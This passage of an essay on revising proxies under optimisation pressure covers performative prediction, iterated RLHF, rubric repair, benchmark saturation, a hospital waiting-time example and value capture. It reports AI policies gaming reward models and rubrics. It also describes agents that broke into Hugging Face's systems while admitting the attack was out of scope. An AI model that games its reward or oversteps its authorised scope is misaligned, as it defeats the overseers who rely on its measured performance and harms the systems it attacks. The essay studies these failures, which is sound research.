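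The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the angle exceeds the assumed limit, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. They also suggest using the rule to tell when a proxy needs more information, so that a developer could improve it and then resume training. That would combine stopping with revision, but they left most of the work for later.

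### When people react to the new proxy

Revising a proxy is harder when people change their behaviour in response to the revision. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this for predictions that affect what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him a higher interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. The bank then refits its model to the new data, which changes the interest rates again.

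Here is a version of one of their examples, with deliberately extreme numbers. A bank has two equally large groups of borrowers and at first predicts a 50% default rate for both, but the actual rates are 70% and 30%. The bank's predictions affect the interest rates it charges, which in turn affect defaults. For every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual default rate moves 2 points in the same direction.

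The bank therefore raises its prediction for the riskier group to 70%, and the actual rate rises to 74%. When the bank then predicts 74%, the rate rises to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the actual rate both settle at 75% for the riskier group and 25% for the safer group. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*, because refitting the model no longer changes it.

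They prove that refitting always settles down if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how strongly the data react to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the formula that scores the model's errors. The larger γ is, the more sharply the score worsens away from its best point, and the larger β is, the more the slope of the score can change when the model or the data change. Each refit leaves the model at most εβ/γ times as far from the stable point as before. If that ratio is 0.2, five refits remove more than 99.9% of the distance.

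If people react too strongly to a prediction, refitting may never settle. Suppose a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, so everyone drives there and it jams. The app is then refitted to that day's traffic and predicts a jam, so everyone stays away and the road is clear. This cycle can continue indefinitely, with the prediction wrong every day.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank with credit records for 18,357 people, who could change three of the ten facts the bank used, such as their number of open credit lines. The bank's model settled within a few refits when these facts were hard to change, but never settled when they were easy enough to change. Their theorem guaranteed that the model would settle only for the weakest of the reactions to it that they simulated.

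The stable point need not be the most accurate one. In the example with two groups, the bank's average squared error is 0.1875 at the stable point. The bank could reduce it to 0.1833 by predicting that 83% of the riskier group will default, even though only 77% would. The exaggerated prediction pushes a few more people into default, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. Borrowers in the riskier group would prefer the stable point. A proxy that no longer needs revision may predict well because it helped to produce the outcomes it predicts.

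*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, emphasises that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of its assumptions fails. But Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that refitting settles for a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. For the traffic app, that would mean using data from both the jam and the empty road.

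All of this assumes that the same model always gets the same reaction. That is reasonable for drivers choosing between two roads, but less so for teachers, who may need a year to learn which questions come up in a new exam and will remember what they learned when the school revises the exam again.

### Seeing the failure

People can revise a proxy only if they find out that it has failed, and several writers on AI doubt that they always will. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI will make people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure quickly and improve by trial and error, but will help far less with goals that are hard to measure. In one of his examples, a police force that has to reduce complaints might at first do so by preventing crime, but later by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. Christiano expected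 people to cope for a while by noticing such problems and improving the proxies. Eventually, he thought, the systems would become too complex to repair by reasoning, so people would have to repair them by trial and error and judge the repairs by another proxy.

A town could respond by surveying a random sample of residents, independently of the police, about crimes they have suffered. This would expose suppressed complaints. It would be less useful against a police force that had learned to make people feel safe when they weren't, which Christiano also feared. His argument is a forecast, and he offered little evidence of how soon the repairs would stop working, but it is a good reason to build independent checks before anyone needs them.

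In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that designers fix the problems they see, so the problems that survive tend to be the ones they can't see. Suppose a proxy has 100 faults and inspectors can detect 80 of them. After enough rounds of revision, the inspectors find nothing wrong, but 20 faults remain, and an optimiser still trying to raise the proxy can exploit only those. The proxy is much better than it was, but the designers can no longer learn much about it from a clean inspection. To learn more, they need a different kind of inspection, as when Regnault changed the glass as well as the temperature.

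The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more general worry, known as recursive Goodhart. When someone says that a proxy has drifted from the true goal, their written version of that goal is probably a better proxy. If they adopt it, it will come under the same pressure, and the process will repeat without end. nostalgebraist concluded that people should avoid optimizing too hard for any explicit target, however good it seems.

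To correct a proxy, people need another one that is wrong in different ways and that they are under less pressure to optimize. The second proxy doesn't have to be the goal itself. Physicists, for example, greatly improved their thermometers without ever having a standard that needed no checking. But different thermometers converged because there was a single physical quantity to measure, and two measures of fairness may never converge, however carefully people revise them. The second proxy can also come under pressure. If a school starts paying teachers based on the exam it had been using as a check, it will need another check.

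### Undoing the harm

In the happiness and beauty examples, the optimiser can always move resources back. If beauty has fallen too far, optimising the next proxy restores it, and the only loss is the time spent without it. The same is roughly true of a website that has ranked its posts badly. A school that neglected history can teach it properly next year, but that won't help the pupils who have left, and revising the proxy used in the heart-drug trial couldn't help the patients who had died.

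Frequent revision doesn't remove this problem and can make it worse if each new proxy is an experiment. Suppose each revision has a 1% chance of causing permanent harm. Over 20 revisions, the chance that at least one causes such harm is about 18%. Wentworth also worried about this kind of case, since people can't learn from a failure that leaves them no second attempt.

Trying a revision on a small scale first limits any damage. If ten schools adopt a new exam and a thousand don't, the other schools also show what would have happened without it. But some harm appears only at full scale. A thousand schools would probably create a market for books of likely questions, even if ten didn't. If the worst outcome is permanent and hard to test for in advance, a cautious stopping rule makes more sense than a plan to fix the proxy later.

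### Correcting faster than others exploit

Yohan John and colleagues (2024), like Neth, call the failure of proxies under pressure "proxy failure". In *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails*, they describe one consequence as a proxy treadmill, in which an organisation repairs its proxy, the people it judges find a way round the repair, and the organisation has to repair the proxy again. Both sides may work harder every year without the proxy getting any better.

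Whether revising a proxy keeps it useful depends on how fast it is revised compared with how fast people learn to game it. Suppose a new exam starts with a perfect accuracy of 100 as a measure of learning, then loses 10 points a year as teachers work out its pattern. If the school replaces it every two years, its accuracy averages 90. If teachers learn to predict new exams five times as fast, the average falls to 50, and the school would have to replace the exam about every five months to get back to 90. The refitting that Perdomo and colleagues describe can't reach a stable exam in this case, because the way teachers react to a given exam keeps changing.

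An organisation doesn't always have to keep revising its proxy, because some revisions make the proxy permanently harder to exploit. Suppose drilling the answer to one history question takes half an hour, and learning the history properly takes 200 hours. If teachers can predict the 20 questions on the exam, drilling takes ten hours, and nearly everyone will drill. If the exam instead draws 20 unpredictable questions from a pool of 500, pupils would have to drill for 250 hours, so learning the history takes less time. The school can keep using that exam for years, even if everybody knows how it works.

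## How has repeated revision worked in practice?

The best evidence on repeated revision comes from AI training. Unlike people who study schools, AI researchers can optimise against a proxy, revise it, optimise again and compare every stage with the same standard.

### Four rounds with a reward model

When Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a fixed reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. Developers often respond by collecting new judgements on the latest answers and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well that works. The language model they trained, known as the policy, had 410 million parameters, and its reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. Each round had six steps:

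1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers add these judgements to the ones from earlier rounds, or discard some or all of the earlier ones.
4. They train a new reward model on the result, always from the same starting point. In some versions they combine it with the earlier reward models.
5. They choose a starting policy, such as the original one or the one from the last round.
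6. They train that policy for 6,000 steps to score well on the reward model.

They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training. In one configuration they had the resources for only four seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 new instructions with both the proxy and the gold model.

In the runs that kept all the judgements and restarted from the original policy each time, the gap between the two scores shrank with every round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's divergence from its original answers reached about 200. By the fourth round, the score was still positive at that divergence. But the gains became smaller after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

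Keeping all the earlier judgements worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data, with 4,000 pairs by the fourth round instead of 1,000. Wolf and colleagues also tried training on a fixed number of judgements drawn from all the rounds. This worked slightly better than using only the newest judgements but not as well as keeping them all, so most of the benefit probably came from having more data and only a little from covering older policies. Averaging the old and new reward models didn't work as well as keeping all the judgements when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, averaging their scores came close by the fourth round.

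The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. A policy carried over from round to round overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the last round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it discards anything useful the policy had learned. A better reward model therefore doesn't reliably undo what a policy learned from a worse one. This is a problem for schools and hospitals, which can't erase what their staff learned from working to an earlier target.

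The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards. The judge was simulated, with the same limits as Gao and colleagues' gold model, and the researchers consulted it 1,000 times a round. The experiment therefore shows what revision can do when the people revising a proxy can check it against the goal as often as they like.

### When retraining makes the errors worse

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) is less optimistic about retraining. The policy writes the answers used to retrain the reward model, so it influences what the next reward model learns. Ordinary training does not account for that influence. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce those errors instead of correcting them.

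In the simplest experiment with a neural network, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and one point had the highest true value. A small reward model was retrained 4,000 times, using a store of only 50 recent examples. The policy first approached the best point, then drifted away. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true value, and a larger model could do much better.

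Their remedy uses the change in an answer's score after retraining:

corrected score = new score + γ × (new score − old score)

Suppose an answer scored 6 before retraining and 5 afterwards. The fall suggests that the reward model had scored it too high, so with γ set to 2 the corrected score is 3. Gauthier and colleagues tested a version of this correction for pairs of answers on a language model with about a billion parameters. An AI judge compared the corrected model's answers to 817 questions with those of an ordinarily trained model. It preferred the corrected model's answers 242 times and the other's 201 times, with 374 ties. A correction that used the simulated true preferences did better, with 440 wins and 256 losses.

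The two studies are compatible because their methods differed. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every judgement and restarting the policy, while Gauthier and colleagues' experiment with points kept few examples and continued with the same policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also reports that earlier methods of updating both models during training collapsed after some number of batches, but that a small change to how the policy learned prevented this.

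### Rubrics that change during training

For open-ended tasks, some developers replace the reward model with a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no criteria for a particular request. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is typically the share of criteria the answer meets. A rubric is easier to repair than a reward model because people can read it and change one line.

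*DR Tulu* (2025) objected that fixed rubrics don't adapt when a policy finds new ways to behave. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), *DR Tulu*'s method keeps adding rules against exploits as they appear. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) paired each request with a reference answer that the language model GPT-4.1 had written in advance and two other models had accepted. During training, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the policy has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that breaks a prohibition scores zero. Otherwise, the judge finds the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a stricter criterion.

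In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric checked only whether the output was a script. The policy wrote a Python program. The judge compared it with the reference and added a rule that the script had to be for a broadcast.

Li and colleagues tested this mainly on models with 7 billion parameters, and tracked how often another AI judge preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, this win rate peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Two general rules against gaming delayed the decline until about step 220. With continual repairs to the rubric, the win rate had reached 47% and was still rising when training ended at step 300. But the policy saw each request only about once every 94 steps, so each rubric was revised only about three times, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen after ten revisions.

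The reference answers mattered as much as the repairs. People agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploits when it had a reference answer, and with 67.1% when it didn't. Careless revision can be worse than leaving a proxy alone, since policies trained with repairs made without a reference answer did worse on two of three benchmarks than policies trained with a fixed rubric.

A more accurate judge can't make up for a poor rubric either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such failures, describes training a model on medical prompts. Among the criteria the model newly appeared to meet, the share that a weak judge had wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge avoided this trend, and the model trained with it got better at meeting the criteria. But judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

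### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

Researchers also revise the benchmarks they use to compare finished models, often because the best models score too close to 100% to tell apart. ARC-AGI, the abstract-reasoning test behind the ARC Prize, is now in its third version. The original puzzles, from 2019, ask the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A harder set followed in 2025, and the third version, released in March 2026, uses interactive environments whose rules the solver has to discover.

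People can solve all of these environments, but the best AI model at launch scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 98% on the original puzzles, got 0.37%. The revision showed that a model could solve nearly all of those puzzles and still fail almost completely in unfamiliar environments.

That gap closed quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and in September the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The same day, the model scored 99.9% when it ran with software that included OpenAI's features for managing its context. Within six months of exposing a large weakness in March, this version of the benchmark therefore had almost no room left to measure improvement, at least with the more helpful software. The two September scores suggest that a benchmark's designers need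 to specify the software as carefully as the tasks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, revised FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems, in a different way. When Tier 4, the hardest part, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems across the whole collection, and left 43 problems in Tier 4. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

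The correction made the scores more trustworthy, but Tier 4 stayed useful for only about three more months. A high score on a sound test can simply mean that models have learned to do what it measures. The test then no longer separates the best models, but its scores aren't necessarily misleading, unlike those from the coding benchmarks whose tests passed bad fixes and failed good ones.

### Better benchmarks or narrower tasks

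Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist who wrote *The Ladder* with Avrim Blum, thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and has studied both where they went wrong and why they still drove progress. The ImageNet and Kaggle results support his hope that benchmarks can be fixed, because years of competition on the same tests seriously inflated few rankings.

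In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that developers relentlessly optimise AI models for imperfect measures such as user approval and benchmark scores. He suspects that a bad measure for one task distorts a model's behaviour on others, because developers keep retraining one general model for many tasks. He recommends models confined to well-defined domains, such as legal work, with simpler measures that are harder to game.

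Acemoglu's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued partly because "peers" were doing it. This is good evidence that agents will break rules to complete a task, but weaker evidence that training on one task had distorted their behaviour on another. Acemoglu admits that nobody can know for sure because the models are opaque.

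Confining a model to one domain would limit the damage from a bad measure and make it easier to list what the measure leaves out. The argument for simplicity is weaker. Asking whether an answer is "a script" is a simple test, and the policy exploited it because it was simple. A law firm could count the contracts its model reviews in a day, which is also simple but doesn't account for the clauses the model misses. Hardt's and Acemoglu's proposals can also work together, because a company that trains a model only for legal work still needs a good test of legal work.

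### Setting up a hospital waiting-time target

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives advice on designing measures of other people's work. The advice rests mostly on examples and reasoning, but the AI experiments support several parts of it. Suppose a health minister wants emergency patients to get the right treatment soon enough, and decides to pay hospitals according to the share of patients who leave the emergency department within four hours of registering.

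The minister should begin by writing down the goal and what the measure omits: the wait before registration, the quality of treatment, and how much longer patients wait once they have passed four hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives her a reason to worry about all three. Manheim recommends asking how people might game a measure before introducing it. A nurse could tell her that a busy hospital might keep patients waiting outside in ambulances, because the clock starts only at registration. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. This preparation takes time, and Manheim thinks the effort should depend on how important the measure is. The hospitals record only registration times, so the minister accepts the flaw for now and plans to watch it.

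Next she needs a check that the hospitals don't control and that doesn't affect their pay. She can use ambulance crews' own records of when they arrive, and have an independent team phone a random sample of patients to ask whether they had to go back to any hospital within a week. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) explains why the official figure isn't enough by itself. The score used in training is bound to rise, whether the answers improve or the policy learns the judge's quirks, so the paper used two outside judges who never saw the rubric.

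Before paying anyone, she should decide what would make her stop. For example, she could suspend the payments if the hospitals' figure exceeds the one based on ambulance records by more than 10 percentage points, or if the share of patients who have to come back rises by more than 3 points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a similar comparison every 20 training steps, between the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. It looks for a widening gap, because a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. Wolf and colleagues had difficulty rescuing overoptimised policies, which is a reason to stop early. Manheim also suggests setting a date to review the measure even if nothing has gone wrong.

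The payments should be modest. Manheim suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of paying more for each further gain, so the minister offers a small bonus to hospitals that reach 90%. But hospitals that have reached 90% may stop trying, and those just below it still have a reason to cheat. Limits can also become targets. Manheim gives the example of airlines, which tried to schedule crews close to the maximum hours once they had to record crews' hours.

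She should choose the patients and records to audit at random, so that hospitals can't prepare for the audit. According to *RubricArmor*, *Rubric Dropout* also uses randomness, removing some of the criteria during training so that the rubric the policies optimise for keeps changing. Manheim warns that people may find randomness unfair and that it can weaken their motivation. Random audits of a fixed measure avoid some of this, because everyone still knows the rules. An audit also has to be large enough to detect a real change. If the share of patients who come back rises from 6% to 10%, we would expect to find 12 in a sample of 200 before the rise and 20 in a sample of 200 after it, a difference that could easily be luck. With 1,000 patients in each sample, we would expect 60 and 100, a difference that luck alone is very unlikely to produce.

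### Two revisions of the target

Suppose the minister follows these steps and gets the following results:

| Stage | Official figure | Left within four hours of reaching the hospital | Came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 80% | 78% | 6% |
| Original target | 91% | 80% | 7% |
| Clock starts on arrival | 86% | 86% | 10% |
| Returning patients count as late | 81% | 86% | 6% |

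Under the original target, the official figure rises by 11 points, but the ambulance records show an improvement of only two. The gap between them is now 11 points, so she suspends the payments. For her first revision, she starts the clock when the patient reaches the hospital and lowers the standard to 85%. This makes the ambulance records part of the target, which gives hospitals a reason to pressure the crews who keep them. She can no longer treat the records as an independent check, so the phone survey becomes more important.

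Waiting times then improve, but the survey finds that 10% of patients have to come back, 4 percentage points more than before the target. She suspends the payments again. To find the cause, she asks experienced doctors to compare the records of patients who came back with those of similar patients whose treatment went well. These records serve the same purpose as Li and colleagues' reference answers. She also looks at hospitals outside the scheme to check whether an epidemic could explain the increase. The doctors find that staff have been sending patients home too early to meet the four-hour limit.

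Under the second revision, a patient who comes back within a week counts as late. The official figure is now only one point higher than it was before the target. But 86% of patients leave within four hours of arriving, up from 78% at the start, and no more of them have to come back than before. Someone who compared only the official figures would think the two revisions had achieved almost nothing. Recalculating the earlier figures by the new rule after each revision would prevent this mistake.

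The new rule brings new ways to cheat. A hospital could discourage patients from returning, or keep them on a ward unnecessarily. Manheim recommends combining several measures, but points out that someone has to work out how people could exploit each one, and that too many measures can leave staff unsure what to focus on.

She should also keep checking for the old tricks. Auditors can compare a few ambulance records with other evidence each month, even after the queues outside have gone. Wolf and colleagues' results give some support to keeping old cases. *AMARIS* (2026), a system for updating rubrics, checks a record of past failures and penalises an exploit more heavily if it comes back. But the work grows as old cases accumulate. The resources needed to train Wolf and colleagues' reward model grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and hospital staff who have to complete a new form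 after every scandal will have less time for patients.

If the target keeps failing, the minister can stop paying for results and use the figures only to find hospitals that need help. Manheim thinks this is often the better use of a measure, and that sometimes it's best not to measure at all. The minister would have to make sure that nobody attached rewards to the figures again. Manheim cites a British reading check that was designed to identify children who needed help, but officials soon used it to judge their teachers and schools.

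## How can a better proxy be told from a changed goal?

The health minister could tell whether revising her waiting-time target had helped because she judged every version by the same goal, which was that patients get the right treatment soon enough. Suppose that after ten years she came to believe that good emergency care just means patients leaving within four hours. Her proxy would then match her goal perfectly, but no patient would be better off as a result.

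But a change of goal isn't always a mistake. A pupil may take up history to learn about battles and find that she cares more about why people fought them. If her school kept improving its test on battles, it would be refining a proxy for a goal she had outgrown. People often work out what they want only by pursuing it, so refining a proxy as if the goal were fixed can lead us to measure the wrong thing.

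### Goals that people work out as they go

The American philosopher John Dewey called the aims that guide people's present activity "ends-in-view". He thought people should treat them much as scientists treat hypotheses, and revise them as they learn what pursuing them involves. A couple who want to live in the country may change their minds after a month of driving three hours a day to work. They learned something about the goal by trying out the means, so they couldn't have settled the goal first and chosen the means afterward.

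The philosopher Henry Richardson gives a more exact account of how a vague goal can become definite without being replaced by a different one. On his account, we *specify* a goal by adding detail about what to do, when, how or for whom, so that anything that achieves the detailed version also achieves the original. For example, "learn to explain events from the documents people left" specifies "learn history", because a pupil who does the first has also done the second. "Get high marks in history" isn't a specification of that goal, since a well-drilled pupil can get high marks without learning much history. This test helps catch a substituted goal, but it doesn't cover people who come to care about something their original goal didn't include.

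Agnes Callard's account of aspiration does cover them. An aspirant tries to acquire a value that she doesn't yet grasp. Someone might take a music class hoping to love symphonies that currently bore her. Until she loves the music, she can't say exactly what she is after, but she suspects that her present view of it is inadequate and expects to see more in it later.

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024), a philosopher at the University of Utah, describes such a change in his own life. He avoided most exercise for his first twenty years because he thought it meant burning calories on a treadmill. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual beginner's aim of moving up a scale that grades climbs by difficulty. Pursuing that aim made him miserable. He began to look for elegant climbs instead, and to do them with as much control as he could, and his trips left him rested and happy. He explains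 this with the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people try out goals and learn from living with them. Their interest, engagement or boredom suggests whether a goal suits them.

Nguyen may have either replaced a bad proxy or changed his goal. If he had always wanted to enjoy climbing, the grades were a poor proxy for that and he found a better one. If he had wanted to be a strong climber, he gave up that goal. He may not have known which he wanted until he tried.

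### When a number replaces the goal

Nguyen mainly writes about a change that can look much the same from outside. *Value capture* happens when people with rich or still developing values meet a simplified version of those values, typically a number from an institution, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to themselves. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he gives the example of someone who joins a social media platform to connect with people and then becomes obsessed with its numbers.

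His most detailed case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before U.S. News & World Report began to rank the schools, applicants often visited them, read about their missions and thought about what they wanted from a legal career. Some schools specialised in corporate law, others in serving poor communities nearby. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to assume they should go to the highest-ranked school that would take them. A school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their unusual missions.

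Nguyen points out that the schools may have responded to incentives without changing their values, but he thinks the applicants' values did change. That is harder to establish, because employers also look at the rankings, which gives ambitious applicants a practical reason to do the same. He relies on Espeland and Sauder, who studied applicants' online discussions and concluded that most applicants cared about rank for its own sake.

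Practical reasons explain less in another of his cases. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to move up the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it.

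People can also use a number without letting it replace their goal. Someone who wants to feel better might aim for a certain number of steps a day, check after a few months whether she feels better, and drop the target if she doesn't. A person subject to value capture keeps walking to meet the target even with bad knees. Nguyen also describes an intermediate case, *application capture*, in which people still sincerely state their old goal but use the number to decide whether they have met it. An academic may say that he wants truth and understanding, yet judge each of his papers by its citations, so asking him about his goals would not reveal the problem.

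Nguyen accepts that value capture is sometimes acceptable. In a vaccination campaign, a clear, shared target may be worth what it leaves out. But he objects that ready-made values fit people less well than values they have adjusted to their own lives. He also doubts that better metrics would solve the problem, which challenges the hope of fixing proxies by revising them. Large institutions need figures that strangers in different places can collect in the same way and add together, so the figures have to leave out whatever takes local knowledge to judge.

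He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who wanted to reward his soldiers equally would have done better to give each of them a hide than ten acres. But only local people could say how much land made a hide, so distant officials preferred acres. Acres were more uniform and easier to check, but they were a worse proxy for a family's living. A tax collector might call the change an improvement, but a soldier given ten acres of poor land would not. Officials could have corrected acreage for soil quality, though, so the example explains why institutions tend towards crude measures but doesn't show that they can never improve them.

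### Managers who treat the measure as the goal

Accounting researchers have studied a similar change in experiments. They call it *surrogation*, when managers lose sight of what a measure represents and treat the measure as the thing itself. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. Managers were more prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

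A later experiment shows how researchers test for this and how hard the results can be to interpret. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to imagine managing a city's water-treatment plant. A consultant had suggested nine ways to save money by changing the chemicals. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but they could lower its quality, which might seriously affect people who were very old, very young or ill. Half of the workers received a fixed payment worth $5. The other half received 20% of whatever they saved, in an experimental currency that Akinyele converted to dollars.

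Akinyele numbered the options from one to nine and took a higher number as a sign of more surrogation. Workers on fixed pay chose 4.56 on average, and those on the bonus chose 6.98. The difference is about one standard deviation, too large to put down to chance with 40 people in each group. Akinyele also told half of the workers that the city council was rigid about saving money and the other half that it was flexible. Their averages, 6.03 and 5.58, were not significantly different.

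These choices don't show that anyone confused savings with good water. A worker who understood the difference would still have earned more by choosing a bigger saving, and the people drinking the water were imaginary. The bonus may have made the workers selfish rather than mistaken. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing the bonus. A seminar abstract, *Surrogation*, reports that the mere presence of a measure is enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. It also reports support for the theory that treating a measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. That fits what Merry observed about the Human Development Index.

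A proxy can come to match a goal because someone improved the proxy, because people found out what they wanted, or because they forgot what they had wanted. Suppose an applicant who wants to study immigration law ranks ten law schools in January and again in June, and the correlation between her ranking and the official one rises from 0.3 to 0.9. She may have discovered that the highly ranked schools teach immigration law better, or she may have stopped caring about immigration law, and the correlation would be the same in both cases.

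### If there is no single true goal

All of this assumes that the applicant wanted something definite in January. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about AI systems that learn human values, Steiner argues that there may be no unique true goal for a proxy to miss. People are physical systems, and an observer has to choose a way of modelling someone to infer what she wants. Several models may fit her equally well but imply different goals.

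Suppose a video site wants to know what a viewer likes. It could go by what she clicks on, what she says she wants to watch, or what she is glad the next day to have watched. On Steiner's view, there may be no further fact that makes one of these her real preference.

This difficulty arises with an AI system that could change the world so much that people have no settled view of the result. Steiner accepts that familiar examples of Goodhart's law don't raise it. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, dolphins rewarded for each piece of litter they bring learn to tear it into smaller pieces. Their trainers misjudged what the reward would produce, and there is no harm in saying that it missed their true goal.

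Goodhart's law then reduces to the claim that optimising for one reading of a person's values can make it diverge from other reasonable readings. The viewer's clicks, stated wishes and later judgements may all favour a good documentary over a dull one. But if the site maximises her clicks, she may end up spending six hours a day on videos of people quarrelling, which she clicks on eagerly but never asks for and regrets the next morning. We can see that the readings have diverged without knowing which is right.

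Steiner therefore wants AI systems to avoid situations where the readings differ greatly, and to consider how people want to be interpreted and how they want conflicts among their wishes settled. A reader replied that new inventions can make every option unfamiliar, so a system can't always stay where the readings agree. Steiner doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and lists many open questions about how to build such a system.

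The argument assumes that even complete knowledge of someone's brain would allow different answers about what she wants. This is a strong assumption, and Steiner doesn't prove it. A goal may exist even if it is hard to infer. But the practical advice holds even if the assumption is false. If the viewer has one true goal that nobody can identify, the site can still only compare different interpretations of it.

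Neth's two conditions for harm require less than the true goal that his results about proxies seem to require. Minimal Balance requires only a best outcome, and Actual Balance only an ordering of outcomes, which can leave some pairs unranked. We can therefore apply the conditions to several readings of the goal at once and keep the conclusions that hold under all of them.

Suppose observers disagree about how much beauty matters to the person who values happiness and beauty. She starts with 3 units of each, and maximising happiness alone would leave her with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

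| Weight on beauty | Value at the start (3, 3) | Value at the end | Value if she starts at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4.5 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Equal | 6 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Double | 9 | 4.25 | 6 |

Starting from (3, 3), the end state is worse on all three readings, and on any other that gives beauty at least 0.42 times the weight of happiness. We can therefore know that the proxy will do harm without settling the exact weight. Starting from (2, 2), the end state is better on two readings and worse on one, so we can't use Actual Balance to settle the matter until we choose between them. Minimal Balance depends less on which reading we choose. The readings differ on which state is best, but the best state includes some beauty on every reading that gives beauty more than about a twentieth of the weight of happiness. Maximising happiness alone misses the best state on all of these readings.

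However, the readings have to stay fixed while the optimiser works. Neth uses his results to explain why value capture is often bad, since people who maximise a proxy eventually end up with less of what they care about. He judges the outcome by what they cared about at the start. Someone who has come to care only about happiness will see the change as a gain, and the model gives no reason to prefer her old ordering to her new one. By the same calculation, the change in Callard's music student would also be bad, because she has wasted many evenings by her old standards.

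### Moving the goalposts

People arguing about machine intelligence often disagree about whether someone has improved a proxy or changed the goal. When an AI system wins at chess, or passes another test that people had associated with intelligence, sceptics respond that this isn't what they meant by intelligence. Their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts.

Neth thinks moving the goalposts is often reasonable. He treats a benchmark as a proxy for intelligence, so if a system can pass it without general intelligence, we have learned something about the benchmark. He says the same of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The test was never a definition of intelligence, so we should revise it when we find out how it falls short. A proxy for a concept with many dimensions will probably need several revisions.

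This defence works only if we can tell, without assuming it, that a system lacks general intelligence. A sceptic who is sure that no machine has general intelligence will find fault with every test a machine passes. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that people can save any theory from refutation by adjusting it after each failure, and the sceptic can easily save "machines are not intelligent" in this way. If she would make that claim whether a machine passed or failed, her belief doesn't depend on the test.

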